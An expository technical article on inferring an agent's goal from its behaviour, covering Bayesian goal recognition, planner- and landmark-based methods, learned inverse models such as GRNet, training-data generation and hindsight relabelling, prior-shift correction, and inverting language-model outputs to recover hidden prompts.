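# Inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour or outputs with learned inverse models

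## Goals, behaviour and the inference from one to the other

Goal inference is working out what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. Artificial intelligence researchers call this field goal recognition and have worked on it since the 1970s. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) lists crime prevention, elderly care, educational software and traffic monitoring among the uses of goal recognition.

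An agent maps goals to behaviour. A route planner turns a destination into a route, and a language model turns an instruction into text. Such a map is a forward model. It takes a goal and returns a probability distribution over behaviour, because many agents act partly at random and several behaviours may achieve a goal equally well. An observer sees the behaviour and wants to infer the goal, or failing that, a probability for each possible goal. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, called this "planning in reverse". A learned inverse model is a trainable function, usually a neural network, that infers goals from behaviour after training on many pairs of a goal and the behaviour that followed from it.

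### Terms

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the agent stands and which doors are open. An action takes the agent from one state to the next. A trajectory, written τ, is the sequence of states and actions the agent passes through. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick actions, and π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), also takes the goal g as input, so the same policy can turn left for one goal and right for another.

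A goal can be a target state, a set of facts to make true ("block A is on block B"), a written instruction, or a reward function. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, and the agent tries to maximise the total. These forms overlap. For example, a target state is equivalent to a reward of one for reaching the target and zero everywhere else.

The same terms apply fairly easily to language models. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the trajectory is the finished output. The goal is the text that conditions the model, called a hidden prompt when the observer cannot see it.

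Observers often miss part of the trajectory. Observability is the share of the agent's actions the observer sees, and goal-recognition experiments commonly test levels of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 100 per cent. A plan complies with a partial observation if it contains the observed actions in the same order, with any number of other actions in between. For example, the plan a, b, c, d, e complies with the observation "a, d" but not with "d, a, c". Observations can also contain noise, meaning actions the agent never took, as when a faulty sensor fires.

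An inverse dynamics model predicts the action that links two successive states, p(a | s, s′). Despite its name, it does not infer the agent's goal. If a robot is in one square and then in the square to the north, the model outputs "moved north", but not where the robot is going. An observer who sees only states might use such a model to fill in the actions before trying to infer the goal.

### Bayes' rule

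The observer's question has a standard answer in probability theory. Let p(g) be the prior, the probability of goal g before any behaviour appears, and p(τ | g) the likelihood, the probability that the forward model produces trajectory τ when the goal is g. Then the posterior, the probability of g once τ has appeared, is

p(g | τ) = p(τ | g) p(g) / Σ p(τ | g′) p(g′),

where the sum runs over all candidate goals g′. For an agent with a goal-conditioned policy, the likelihood is the product of π(a | s, g) over the steps of the trajectory, times the probabilities with which the environment responds to each action. The environment's responses do not depend on the goal, so they cancel between numerator and denominator, and only the policy matters.

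Suppose an agent has one of two goals, A or B, which are equally likely at the start. At each junction it turns left with probability 0.9 if its goal is A and 0.2 if its goal is B, and otherwise turns right. The observer sees two left turns, which have probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 under A and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 under B. The equal priors cancel, so the posterior for A is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.04), or about 0.95.

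The posterior depends on the prior and on how likely the observed turns are under each goal. After a single left turn, the probability of A is 0.9 / 1.1, or about 0.82. A left turn followed by a right turn has probability 0.09 under A and 0.16 under B, which lowers the probability of A to 0.36. This is because the right turn is eight times as likely under B, while the left turn is only 4.5 times as likely under A. If the prior for A had been 0.1 instead of 0.5, the two left turns would have raised its probability to only 0.69. If both goals led to left turns equally often, the posterior would equal the prior however many turns were observed.

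All of this assumes the likelihood is known. Methods used before learned inverse models obtained it by writing down a forward model and running it.

### Inference with an explicit planner

Ramírez and Geffner began in 2009 with a version that either keeps or rules out each candidate goal. Their observer has a description of the domain (the possible actions, what each requires and what each changes), a list of candidate goals and a sequence of observed actions. They assume the agent follows a lowest-cost plan for its goal, so the observer keeps a candidate only if some lowest-cost plan for it fits the observations. To check this with ordinary planning software, Ramírez and Geffner turn each observation into an additional goal and test whether achieving the original goal plus these additions costs more than achieving the original goal alone.

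Their worked example has six lettered blocks and three candidate words, "year", "yeast" and "tray". The observer sees the agent lift T off A, lift R off E, and later pick T up. Each word takes at least 14 actions to build. A 14-action plan for "tray" can include the three observed moves in order, but including them makes the plan for either of the other words longer, so "tray" is the only candidate left.

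The weakness is that real agents dither. One wasted step can leave no candidate standing, since no cheapest plan for any goal contains it. In 2010 Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the filter with Bayes' rule. For each goal G and observation O they compute two costs, that of the cheapest plan that complies with O and that of the cheapest plan that does not. With Δ for the first minus the second, the likelihood is

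P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β Δ)),

where β is a positive constant that sets how strongly the agent prefers cheap plans. In one of their illustrations an agent wanders across an 11-by-11 grid, where diagonal steps cost √2. After six steps, reaching goal A costs 7 + 3√2 (about 11.2) for a path that complies with what the observer saw and 1 + 5√2 (about 8.1) for one that does not, so Δ is about 3.2. For goal C the difference is only about 0.8. With β set to 1 the likelihoods come to roughly 0.04 and 0.30, and C comes out well ahead. Neither goal drops out, though, and the agent is free to turn out to be heading somewhere else, as in fact it is.

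The formula is an approximation because it compares only the best plan that fits the observation with the best plan that doesn't, ignoring how many plans of each kind there are. If a goal has four plans of equally low cost and one of them fits the observation, the formula gives even odds of fitting, when the odds should be one to three. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this, and consider the approximation reasonable when low-cost plans are much more probable than high-cost ones and the best plans are unique or differ in cost.

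Each inference requires solving two planning problems per candidate goal, or 40 for the 20 candidate words in the blocks domain. An optimal planner took between 1,184 and 2,100 seconds on average for each recognition problem, depending on observability. A greedy planner, which stops at the first plan it finds, took about 53 seconds, but at full observability it ranked the true goal among the most likely in only 73 per cent of problems, compared with 100 per cent for the optimal planner. More computation could not make up for missing observations. At 10 per cent observability, even the optimal planner left an average of six words tied for first place.

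Those figures date from 2010 and reflect the hardware of the time, and later ones are far lower. Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming*, ran the same approach on 12 domains with roughly 6 to 20 candidate goals each, and it took an average of 0.29 seconds per problem on clean observations. But they also prove that exact recognition by cost difference is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory. No known algorithm solves all such problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size.

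### Landmark counting

One way to save time is to use landmarks instead of planning. A landmark is a fact that must hold, or an action that must occur, at some point in every plan for a goal. To get block A onto block B, the agent must at some point be holding A while nothing sits on B. Pereira and colleagues extract the landmarks of each candidate goal once, at the start, and then score the goal by the share of its landmarks that the observed actions have achieved. A second version of the score gives more weight to landmarks that few other candidates share, since a step that every goal requires gives little evidence about which goal the agent has.

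Counting takes almost no time, with an average that rounds to 0.0 seconds in the comparison by Meneguzzi and colleagues. Its accuracy depends heavily on what the observer sees. They measure accuracy by the agreement ratio, which compares the set of goals a method returns with the set an exact computation would return, dividing the number of goals in both sets by the number in either. The noisy condition adds random actions equal to a fifth of the sequence.

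| Observability | Planning, clean | Landmarks, clean | Planning, noisy | Landmarks, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 30% | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| 70% | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.89 |

When only one action in ten is visible, the observer may see no landmarks, so there is nothing to count. Planning does better in this case because it reasons about complete plans. Landmark counting does better when the observations are noisy, because a plan that complies with them must also accommodate the spurious actions. Meneguzzi and colleagues' own method estimates plan costs with a linear program instead of a search. It averages 0.80 on the clean problems, against 0.77 for planning and 0.70 for landmarks, and takes 0.63 seconds.

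### Inverse planning and agents that plan badly

Cognitive scientists arrived at the same inversion as a theory of how people infer each other's goals. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) model the agent as a planner in a Markov decision problem, which specifies the states, the actions available in each, and the effects and costs of those actions. The agent picks each action with a probability that rises with its expected value, and a parameter β again sets how reliably it picks the best. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over goals given the observed actions.

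To test the model, researchers asked 16 people to watch a dot move through a simple maze with three marked destinations and rate how likely each was to be the dot's goal. When the dot went around a wall with a gap in it, people lowered their rating of the destination for which the gap would have been a shortcut. They didn't do this when the dot took the same path around a solid wall. The model reproduced this pattern because a planner heading for that destination would probably have used the gap. A version that allowed the goal to change partway fitted people's ratings better than one with a single fixed goal, so an agent's goal may not stay the same even in a simple maze.

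The computation in this kind of inference goes into solving the decision problem for every goal, over every state the agent might occupy. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) timed a baseline that works this way. Preparation took 2.2 seconds in a taxi domain with 125 states and three goals, and 18,038 seconds (around five hours) in a network-intrusion domain with about 10³⁰ states and 20 goals. Even then, the computation had sampled too few states to be useful, so the baseline picked the right goal 5 per cent of the time, the same as guessing.

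The alternative, sequential inverse plan search, assumes that the agent does not plan everything in advance either. The simulated agent searches for a plan until a randomly drawn budget runs out, carries out the partial plan it has, and then searches again. The observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. With every new observation, it extends the plans that have run out and reweights each hypothesis by how well it predicted what happened. It drops hypotheses with low weight, but the full algorithm can bring back discarded goals that start to look plausible again.

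The algorithm can also infer a goal that the agent can no longer reach, whereas the cost-difference formula assumes that the goal is still reachable. In one test, an agent needs to collect two keys at the bottom of the maze, but it uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem it wants, so its plan fails. The algorithm still infers the right gem, because a short-sighted planner would make that mistake. Across four domains, preparation took 3.3 to 375 seconds, and processing each further observed step took 0.7 to 6.6 seconds. Three-quarters of the way through a trajectory, the top-ranked goal was correct in 67 to 91 per cent of cases. The exhaustive baseline was more accurate in the small taxi domain, at 92 per cent against the algorithm's 67.

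### Learning the posterior from examples

Every method so far needs a hand-written forward model, and most run it again for each new observation. A classifier can avoid both the hand-written model and the repeated runs. Maynard, Duhamel and Kabanza (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning*, treat the problem as supervised learning, in which the input is an observed sequence, the label is the true goal, and the network outputs a probability for each candidate goal. The loss function links these probabilities to Bayes' rule.

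Draw a goal g from the prior, run the forward model to get a trajectory τ, and repeat many times. Let q(g | τ) be the probability that the network assigns to the true goal. The cross-entropy loss on one pair is −log q(g | τ), which is small when the network gave the true goal a high probability. Adding and subtracting log p(g | τ), the true log posterior, splits the expected loss in two:

E[−log q(g | τ)] = H(g | τ) + E[KL(p(· | τ) ‖ q(· | τ))].

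The first term, H(g | τ) = E[−log p(g | τ)], is the conditional entropy of the goal, which is the average uncertainty about the goal that remains for an ideal observer who has seen the behaviour. It does not depend on the network. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over trajectories. For one trajectory, the divergence is the sum over goals of p(g | τ) log [p(g | τ) / q(g | τ)], and it measures how far the network's distribution is from the true one. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Training can therefore lower the loss only by moving q towards the true posterior.

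In the left-turn example, the two goals are equally likely before any turn, so there is one bit of uncertainty. Averaged over everything the agent might do at two junctions, about 0.39 bits remain, and no classifier can have a lower expected loss. A classifier that always answers "fifty-fifty" has a loss of 1 bit, of which 0.61 is divergence. Overconfidence also adds to the loss. A classifier that answers 0.99 for A after two left turns, when the true probability is 0.95, has about 0.05 bits of extra loss on those cases.

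The derivation never uses the value of p(τ | g), so training needs only samples from the forward model, and the agent can be a black box. The network also doesn't need to see the whole trajectory. If training hides 70 per cent of the actions, the same derivation holds with the visible part in place of τ, and the network approaches the posterior given that part. Calculating this posterior exactly would require summing over every way of filling the gaps.

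The network approaches the posterior only if it is flexible enough to represent it, training finds a good solution, and there are enough training pairs that it does not simply memorise them. Even then, it approaches the posterior under the training distribution. If A was the goal in half of the training pairs but is the goal in a tenth of real cases, the network will give A a probability of 0.95 after two left turns, when the correct probability is 0.69.

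### Amortised inference

Amortised inference means training a network once so that each later inference takes only a single pass through it. Maynard and colleagues argue that even fast, approximate planners take too long for most real-time applications. They also describe a method that does the computation in advance without any learning, which Masters and Sardiña developed for navigation. It stores the travel costs between places in a table and scores each goal by the cost of reaching it from the agent's last seen position minus the cost of reaching it from the agent's start. Maynard and colleagues note that there is no well-known way to compute and store such a table accurately for every combination of start and goal in an arbitrary domain. A trained network is in effect an approximate substitute for the table.

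Whether training an inverse model is worthwhile depends on how often the observer will use it. Producing one training pair takes one run of the forward model, whereas recognition by planning with 20 candidate goals takes 40 planner calls per inference. If the planning problems are of similar difficulty, generating 10,000 training pairs takes as many planner calls as 250 inferences. An observer with only a handful of trajectories to explain is better off running the planner, but one that has to watch thousands of agents or answer within milliseconds has a good reason to train a model.

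Whatever its speed, the planner can handle a new goal once someone writes the goal down and adds it to the list, whereas a classifier with one output for each training goal has no output for a new one. Baker and colleagues make a related point, arguing that modelling action as rational allows predictions in new situations without a large dataset of earlier behaviour.

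## How the labelled training examples are made

An inverse model needs thousands of training examples of behaviour labelled with the true goal, but real-world behaviour seldom comes with such labels, so researchers mostly generate the examples themselves. They draw a goal from some distribution, run the forward model on it, record the behaviour and keep the goal as the label. Most then delete part of the record so that the network learns to handle the incomplete data it will receive in use.

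The resulting pairs are samples from p(g) p(τ | g), as the cross-entropy argument requires. The posterior that the network learns therefore depends on the choice of goals, agent and deletions.

### Plans from a planner

*Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task* (Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues, 2022) describes GRNet, a neural goal recogniser for planning domains. To make its training examples, the researchers used an ordinary planner, LPG, as the agent. They generated random problems of different sizes in six domains, including the blocks domain and several kinds of delivery problem, and LPG solved each problem up to four times. LPG suits the task because it can produce a requested number of different plans, which need not be optimal. From each plan, the researchers kept a random 30 to 70 per cent of the actions in their original order. This gave 55,000 examples per domain, each pairing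 the observed actions with the true goal.

Half the test plans came from LPG and half from a second planner, LAMA. The starting states also varied. The plans for a problem's candidate goals all began from the same state in the older benchmark that this dataset extends, which limits how varied the observed actions can be.

Chiari and colleagues tested how much training data the network needs in one domain, Satellite, where satellites collect observations and send them to the ground. With a fifth of the training set (11,000 pairs), accuracy stayed below 40 per cent at 30, 50 and 70 per cent observability. With three-fifths it passed 60 per cent, and doubling the full set to 110,000 pairs raised it only slightly. Accuracy was probably low with 11,000 pairs because Satellite has 33,225 possible actions. With roughly eight visible actions per example, each action would appear only two or three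 times on average. Domains with fewer actions might need less data, but the researchers ran this test only on Satellite.

### Trajectories from trained agents

A planner needs a description of every action, which may not exist for a robot arm or a car park. Shamir and Mirsky (2025), in *GRAML*, instead train agents by reinforcement learning and record their behaviour. They first choose base goals, which should ideally cover the space of possible goals. One version of the method trains a separate agent for each of five base goals, for 300,000 steps each. The other trains a single goal-conditioned policy for a million steps and uses it to produce trajectories for 20 base goals.

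When a network is trained to compare trajectories, each training example is a pair of them, labelled 1 if both agents had the same goal and 0 if they had different ones. The labels don't name the goals, so the network learns only how alike two trajectories are and can handle goals absent from training. Pairing also produces more examples from the same data, since 100 trajectories make 4,950 different pairs. Most of these will be mismatches, though. If both goals are drawn at random from a set of five, about four pairs in five will have the label 0.

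Shamir and Mirsky delete steps either by cutting a trajectory off at some point or by dropping steps throughout. At 30 per cent observability in their grid environments, average accuracy was 0.35 when the network was given only the opening of the trajectory and 0.63 when it was given scattered steps, some of which would usually fall near the destination. GRNet's training examples all have scattered gaps, so they are a poor match for an observer who has to name the goal while the agent is still on its way.

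The choice of base goals also matters. Shamir and Mirsky, who picked the five by hand and the 20 at random, warn that the network may fail to recognise goals in any region that the training trajectories leave out. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2025), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, automate the choice. Their algorithm records the states the agent has visited, estimates how densely they cover the space, and makes the most isolated one the next goal. The agent tries to reach it, and the inverse model trains on the trajectory with the commanded goal as the label. That label is correct even if the agent never arrives. But the inverse model is guaranteed to learn the right posterior only once the policy is optimal, and early trajectories come from a half-trained agent.

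### Outputs from a language model

For language models, the first step is easy because large collections of prompts already exist. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) took the hidden prompts for their method, PILS, from 2M Instructions, a collection of about two million instructions. They ran each prompt through the target model, such as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to next tokens at every step. The target always produced its most probable token, so each prompt had exactly one output.

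Training took 100 passes through the data, and rerunning the target model each time would have been slow, so Nazir and colleagues saved its outputs to disk. Storage then became the bottleneck. Outputs of 16 steps took over 500 gigabytes even after compression, or about 250 kilobytes per prompt. Stopping after 16 steps also removes any evidence that would have appeared later in the output, much as deletion removes evidence from plans.

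The labels in this recipe are all instructions of the kind found in datasets. System messages, which developers write to set a model's behaviour, look rather different, and PILS recovers them much less well. Nazir and colleagues think this is partly because developers train models to keep such messages private, and that a large and varied collection of real system messages would help a lot.

In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) avoid outside prompts in the main stage of training. They worry that a network trained on natural text will guess prompts from its knowledge of the dataset rather than from how the target model turns prompts into responses. Instead, they start from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in the vocabulary of their target, the small open model Qwen3-0.6B, and sample one continuation, up to a total length of 256 tokens. One pass over the vocabulary produces about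 38 million tokens and takes around an hour on a single A100 graphics processor. Each pass samples new continuations, which worked better than reusing old ones.

Researchers reverse the order of the tokens in each sequence and train a new network to predict each token from the ones that originally followed it. The sequences need no separate labels, because any opening stretch counts as the prompt for the rest. Given a response, the trained network generates the prompt backwards, starting with its last token.

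A network trained on the target model's own text instead of a dataset's prompts still learns a prior. In that text, every first token is equally common, so "How" opens a sequence no more often than a stray bracket does, unlike in the prompts people type. A short second stage of training uses 400 real prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, together with the target model's responses to them. Suhail and colleagues find that this stage mainly improves the format of the recovered prompts. Networks trained on the 400 prompts alone did not learn to invert the model.

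### Hindsight relabelling

In reinforcement learning, an agent that is rewarded only for reaching its goal learns nothing from a failed attempt. In 2017 Andrychowicz and colleagues proposed hindsight experience replay, which replaces the original goal with a state that the agent did reach. If an agent sent to the kitchen ends up in the hall, the attempt is relabelled as a successful trip to the hall. In the three variants that *MapGo* (2021) describes, the new goal is the last state of the trajectory, a random state after the current step, or a state from anywhere in the trajectory. *GCHR* (2025) explains that relabelling with later states guarantees a positive reward, so the agent can learn even from failed attempts.

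The same relabelling could produce training data for an inverse model from any recorded trajectory, even if nobody knows what the agent was trying to do. However, it is much safer for training a policy. A policy can learn from the environment's responses under a new label because the response to an action doesn't depend on the agent's goal. But the agent's choice of actions does depend on the goal. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) notes that a policy generally acts differently for the old goal and the new one, so a relabelled trajectory is not a sample of what the agent would do for the new goal. Some reinforcement learning algorithms can account for this, but the standard recipe for training an inverse model can't, because it relies on the trajectories being samples from p(τ | g).

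Suppose an agent sent to A gets there 70 per cent of the time and otherwise ends up at B, while an agent sent to B always arrives. If the two goals are equally common, then 0.3 / 1.3, or 23 per cent, of the trajectories that end at B belong to agents that were trying to reach A. Relabelling by the last state gives every trajectory that ends at B the label B. A network trained on those labels learns to predict the goal from the end point alone, even when early steps point clearly to A.

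*Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (2020) describes a case where the last state is exactly the right label, which requires a reward of minus infinity for ending anywhere other than the goal and zero otherwise. An agent with that reward never finishes in the wrong place, so its end point is its goal. Real agents get stuck, run out of time and make mistakes, so labels made this way can be wrong. For example, the agent that wasted a key in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' maze would have the dead end labelled as its goal.

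Hindsight relabelling also assumes that each state achieves only one goal. In the blocks domain, where a goal is a set of facts, a final arrangement in which ten facts hold satisfies 1,023 goals, one for every non-empty subset of those facts. An agent can also achieve its goal only briefly. In an example from Wantlin and colleagues, the goal is to toss a ball to a certain height, but the ball has come back down by the last state. Labelling with the most-visited state is no more reliable, because an agent may spend most of its time in states that are easy to reach.

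One way to repair a relabelled example is to run the agent again on the new task. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) treats a failed attempt at one task as a success at another, and uses this relabelling to build a store of written advice for language agents. Rerunning the agent on the new task may produce a different trajectory. Relabelling raised the share of successful examples from half to about two-thirds, and agents that used the advice completed more tasks on every benchmark tested. BREW does not train an inverse model, but training one would need reruns like these, because the agent is then really pursuing the new goal.

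### Correcting for a different mix of goals

However researchers make the training data, they build in assumptions about how common each goal will be among the agents observed later, how competent those agents will be, and which route they will prefer when several would work. GRNet learns from complete plans that always succeed, and these plans reflect the routes LPG tends to choose, including its detours. An observer can correct a wrong assumption about how common the goals are without retraining the model.

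Write p_old for probabilities in the training data and p_new for probabilities where the observer uses the model. Bayes' rule holds in both settings, so each gives an expression for the likelihood p(τ | g). If the likelihood is the same in both, the two expressions are equal, and solving for the new posterior gives

p_new(g | τ) = p_old(g | τ) w(g) / Σ p_old(g′ | τ) w(g′), where w(g) = p_new(g) / p_old(g).

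The observer multiplies the network's probability for each goal by that goal's new prior divided by its old one, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. In the two-goal example, the network was trained on equal numbers of A and B, and it gives A a probability of 0.953 after two left turns. If B is in fact nine times as common as A, the weight for A is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and the weight for B is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. Multiplying gives 0.191 for A and 0.085 for B, and rescaling gives A a probability of 0.69, the same as Bayes' rule gave directly.

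*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) calls the formula well known. It applies when the frequencies of the classes change but the likelihoods do not, which *Shift Happens* (2021) calls prior probability shift. In goal inference, agents with a given goal must still behave as they did in training, and the observer must know the new frequencies of the goals. If these are unknown, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives ways to estimate either the new prior or the ratio of the two priors.

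The correction has limits even when its condition holds. It assumes the network's probabilities are accurate, so any overconfidence remains after reweighting. It cannot handle a goal that never occurred in training, because that goal's old prior is zero and its weight is undefined. For hidden prompts, the sum runs over every possible text, so in practice an observer could reweight only a shortlist of candidates.

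### Agents unlike those in the training data

No comparable formula exists for a change in how agents behave, because such a change alters the likelihood itself. Experimental results vary widely on how much this matters.

GRNet was trained on plans from the planner LPG, but in five of the six domains its accuracy on plans from another planner, LAMA, was within about two percentage points of its accuracy on LPG's. The exception was DriverLog, a delivery domain with drivers and trucks, where accuracy at 30 per cent observability was 64.9 per cent on LPG's plans and 57.9 per cent on LAMA's. At 70 per cent observability, the gap was 4.6 points.

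Two planners may not be much of a test, however. In *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) argue that existing goal-recognition datasets all share the biases of planners based on heuristic search, among which they include LPG and LAMA. They used a different kind of planner to make five plans for each goal, then tested landmark counting on them. In one blocks problem with half the actions visible, landmark counting identified the goal from only one of the five plans. Across the dataset at that level, precision (the share of selected goals that are right) was 80 per cent when the recogniser had to succeed on at least half of a goal's five plans, and 54 per cent when it had to succeed on all of them. With every action visible, the stricter requirement hardly lowered precision. Some of the drop would occur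 with any planner, since five successes are harder to achieve than three and each plan is missing different actions. Landmark counting also involves no training, so the experiment can't show how well a learned model would perform.

An agent's habits can reduce a recogniser's accuracy much more than a change of planner can. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes a person who always walks to the grocery shop through a park to the north, though another route, starting east, is just as short. When this person sets off east, a recogniser that assumes only efficient behaviour rates the shop and the workplace as equally likely goals. One trained on the person's earlier walks infers the workplace. In a 9-by-9 grid with agents of this sort, a recogniser that had learned optimal behaviour by reinforcement learning scored only 0.3 to 0.5 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of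 1. Recognisers that learned a policy for each goal from demonstrations with the same habits were almost perfect. This is good evidence for collecting training data from the agents one expects to observe, although the experiment did not test recognisers on habits different from those they had learned.

The largest measured losses are for language models. Nazir and colleagues trained PILS on outputs from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and applied it to two other models without retraining. They scored the recovered prompts by token F1, which combines the share of recovered tokens that are in the true prompt with the share of the true prompt's tokens that were recovered. Alpaca Code contains coding requests, and Anthropic HH contains prompts from research on helpful and harmless assistants.

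| Model that produced the outputs | 2M Instructions | Alpaca Code | Anthropic HH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat (as in training) | 84.2 | 82.9 | 57.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 47.4 | 48.0 | 23.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 37.7 | 43.1 | 19.1 |

Part of the loss may come from converting the other models' probabilities into the inverter's input format. But the score of an older inverter that needs no conversion also fell, from 70.9 on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to 43.6 on the 13-billion-parameter version. Nazir and colleagues suspect that their inverter relies on quirks of the model it was trained on. An inverter that takes only text as input, and so has fewer quirks to rely on, scored 61.0 on Mistral's responses to the 2M Instructions prompts.

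An inverse model that reads only text can still perform much worse on another model's responses. When Suhail and colleagues applied their Qwen inverse model to responses from Llama 2 7B Chat, token F1 fell from 64 to 12. Similarity in meaning, which they measure by comparing numerical representations of the original and recovered prompts, fell only from 86 to 84. They take this as a sign that the recovered prompts still have roughly the right content. This is weak evidence because Nazir and colleagues stopped reporting this kind of measure after finding that it tends to be very high for every method.

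The obvious remedy is to train on a wider range of agents. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and Song (2018) trained an observer network on populations of random, rule-based and reinforcement-learning agents in simple grid worlds. The network learned general expectations about how agents behave, then adjusted them to each new agent after a few observations. Shamir and Mirsky vary the agents less, rotating among three reinforcement learning algorithms so that the training and test agents learned in different ways. However, a network trained on a mix of agents learns a posterior averaged over all of them, which is less sharp than one fitted to a single agent whose habits the observer knows.

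## Classifiers that read a goal from a sequence of actions

The simplest learned inverse model has one output for each candidate goal, and a final softmax step turns the outputs into probabilities that sum to one. According to Maynard and colleagues, Min and colleagues were among the first to recognise goals with only a neural network, in 2014. Their network inferred a player's objective in the game Crystal Island from a sequence of the player's actions. In 2016 they switched to a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward. Both networks used hand-designed features instead of raw clicks and key presses, and the researchers did not systematically compare either network's results with a planner's.

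In 2019, Maynard and colleagues compared neural networks with two cost-based methods. In their navigation test, an agent crosses a map from the video game StarCraft towards one of five destinations, and the observer sees the first 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of its path. The researchers trained three networks on 100 paths from a single map and repeated this for ten maps. A convolutional network, which processes the map and path as an image, was the most accurate. Both it and a plain fully connected network were more accurate than Masters and Sardiña's table of travel costs, but neither was faster. In four other domains, including the blocks domain, a network trained on 1,000 to 3,000 examples was almost always more accurate than Ramírez and Geffner's cost-difference method with an optimal planner. The network took about a millisecond per prediction, while the planner took minutes and sometimes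 hours.

A network can beat a method that knows the exact cost of every route. Maynard and colleagues attribute this to the program that generated the paths, which tended to choose the same route to a destination even when others were just as short. The networks learned those routes, whereas a method that uses only costs cannot distinguish between equally short ones. Maynard and colleagues defend the test on the grounds that people also tend to take the same road each time, but a network benefits from this only if it has learned the habits of the people it observes.

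Because the network has one output per goal, adding a sixth destination would require a sixth output and retraining, and a new map requires training from scratch. Borrajo, Gopalakrishnan and Potluru (2020), in *Goal Recognition via Model-based and Model-free Techniques*, likewise train a separate model for every list of goals. Maynard and colleagues tried to avoid this by training a fourth network on all the maps. It assigns a probability to every cell of the grid, so the destinations can be anywhere. It could match a complete path to its destination, but early in the path its accuracy was close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five goals.

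### GRNet: one output per fact

In planning domains, a goal is a set of facts, so GRNet, a recogniser by Chiari and colleagues, has one output for each fact that could be part of a goal. It evaluates whole goals only after the network has run. Its input is the names of the observed actions, in order, and it doesn't need the starting state or a description of what the actions do.

In the blocks domain, Chiari and colleagues allow for 22 blocks. This gives 968 possible actions: picking up or putting down any of the 22 blocks, and stacking or unstacking any of the 462 ordered pairs. It also gives 506 possible facts, since any block can be on any other, on the table, or clear (with nothing on top of it).

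1. An embedding layer replaces each action with a list of 119 numbers, which the network learns during training.
2. An LSTM with 354 units goes through these lists in order and produces an output after each action.
3. An attention layer gives each of these outputs a weight and averages them, which produces a single summary of the whole sequence.
4. A final layer turns the summary into 506 outputs between 0 and 1, one for each fact.

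The loss function is binary cross-entropy, which treats every fact as a separate yes-or-no question:

L = −Σ [y_f log o_f + (1 − y_f) log(1 − o_f)].

The sum runs over all facts, o_f is the output for fact f, and y_f is 1 if f is in the true goal and 0 otherwise. As with ordinary cross-entropy, the expected loss is lowest when each output equals the probability that its fact is in the goal, given the observed actions.

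GRNet scores each candidate goal by adding up the outputs for its facts, so score(G) = Σ o_f over the facts f in G, and picks the candidate with the highest score. In Chiari and colleagues' worked example, the agent picks up block C, stacks it on B and then picks up F. The first candidate goal is to have C on B (output 1.000) and F on C (0.017), which gives a score of 1.017. The second is to have H on F (0.003) and G on H (0.000), which gives 0.003, so GRNet picks the first. Nearly all of the first candidate's score comes from C on B, which the agent has already achieved. The output for F on C is very low even though the agent is holding F, but the first candidate still scores higher because both outputs for the second are close to zero.

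The candidate list matters only at this last stage, so it can change without retraining. The 506 facts form 127,765 pairs, and GRNet can score any pair that is a possible goal, as well as larger sets, even if the combination never occurred in training. However, the network has no output for a new fact and no embedding for a new action. If someone adds a 23rd block, the network can't process the actions that move it or predict where it should go. Shamir and Mirsky point out that GRNet also depends on a complete list of facts. In a continuous environment, someone would first have to divide positions into a finite number of cells.

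### Adding up the facts

If the outputs are accurate probabilities, a candidate's score is the expected number of its facts that belong to the true goal. This is not the probability that the candidate is the true goal, and it favours candidates with more facts. Because no output is negative, a goal can never outscore a larger goal that contains it. The bias can also affect goals with no facts in common. For example, a candidate with two facts at 0.9 each scores 1.8, while one with six facts at 0.35 each scores 2.1, even though each of those six facts is probably not part of the goal.

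A rule closer to Bayes' would count unlikely facts against a candidate. If the facts were independent, the probability that the goal is exactly G would be the product of o_f for every fact in G and 1 − o_f for every other fact. Taking logarithms and dropping the part that is the same for all candidates leaves

Σ log [o_f / (1 − o_f)] over the facts f in G.

An output below 0.5 now lowers the score. The two-fact candidate gets 4.4 and the six-fact candidate gets −3.7, which reverses their order. But this rule can penalise the correct goal early in a plan, when the agent has not yet acted on some parts of it. In the blocks example, the low output for F on C would lower the correct candidate's score by 4.1. Dividing the plain sum by the number of facts is no better, because it favours small goals. A candidate containing only C on B would score 1.000, higher than the true goal's 0.51.

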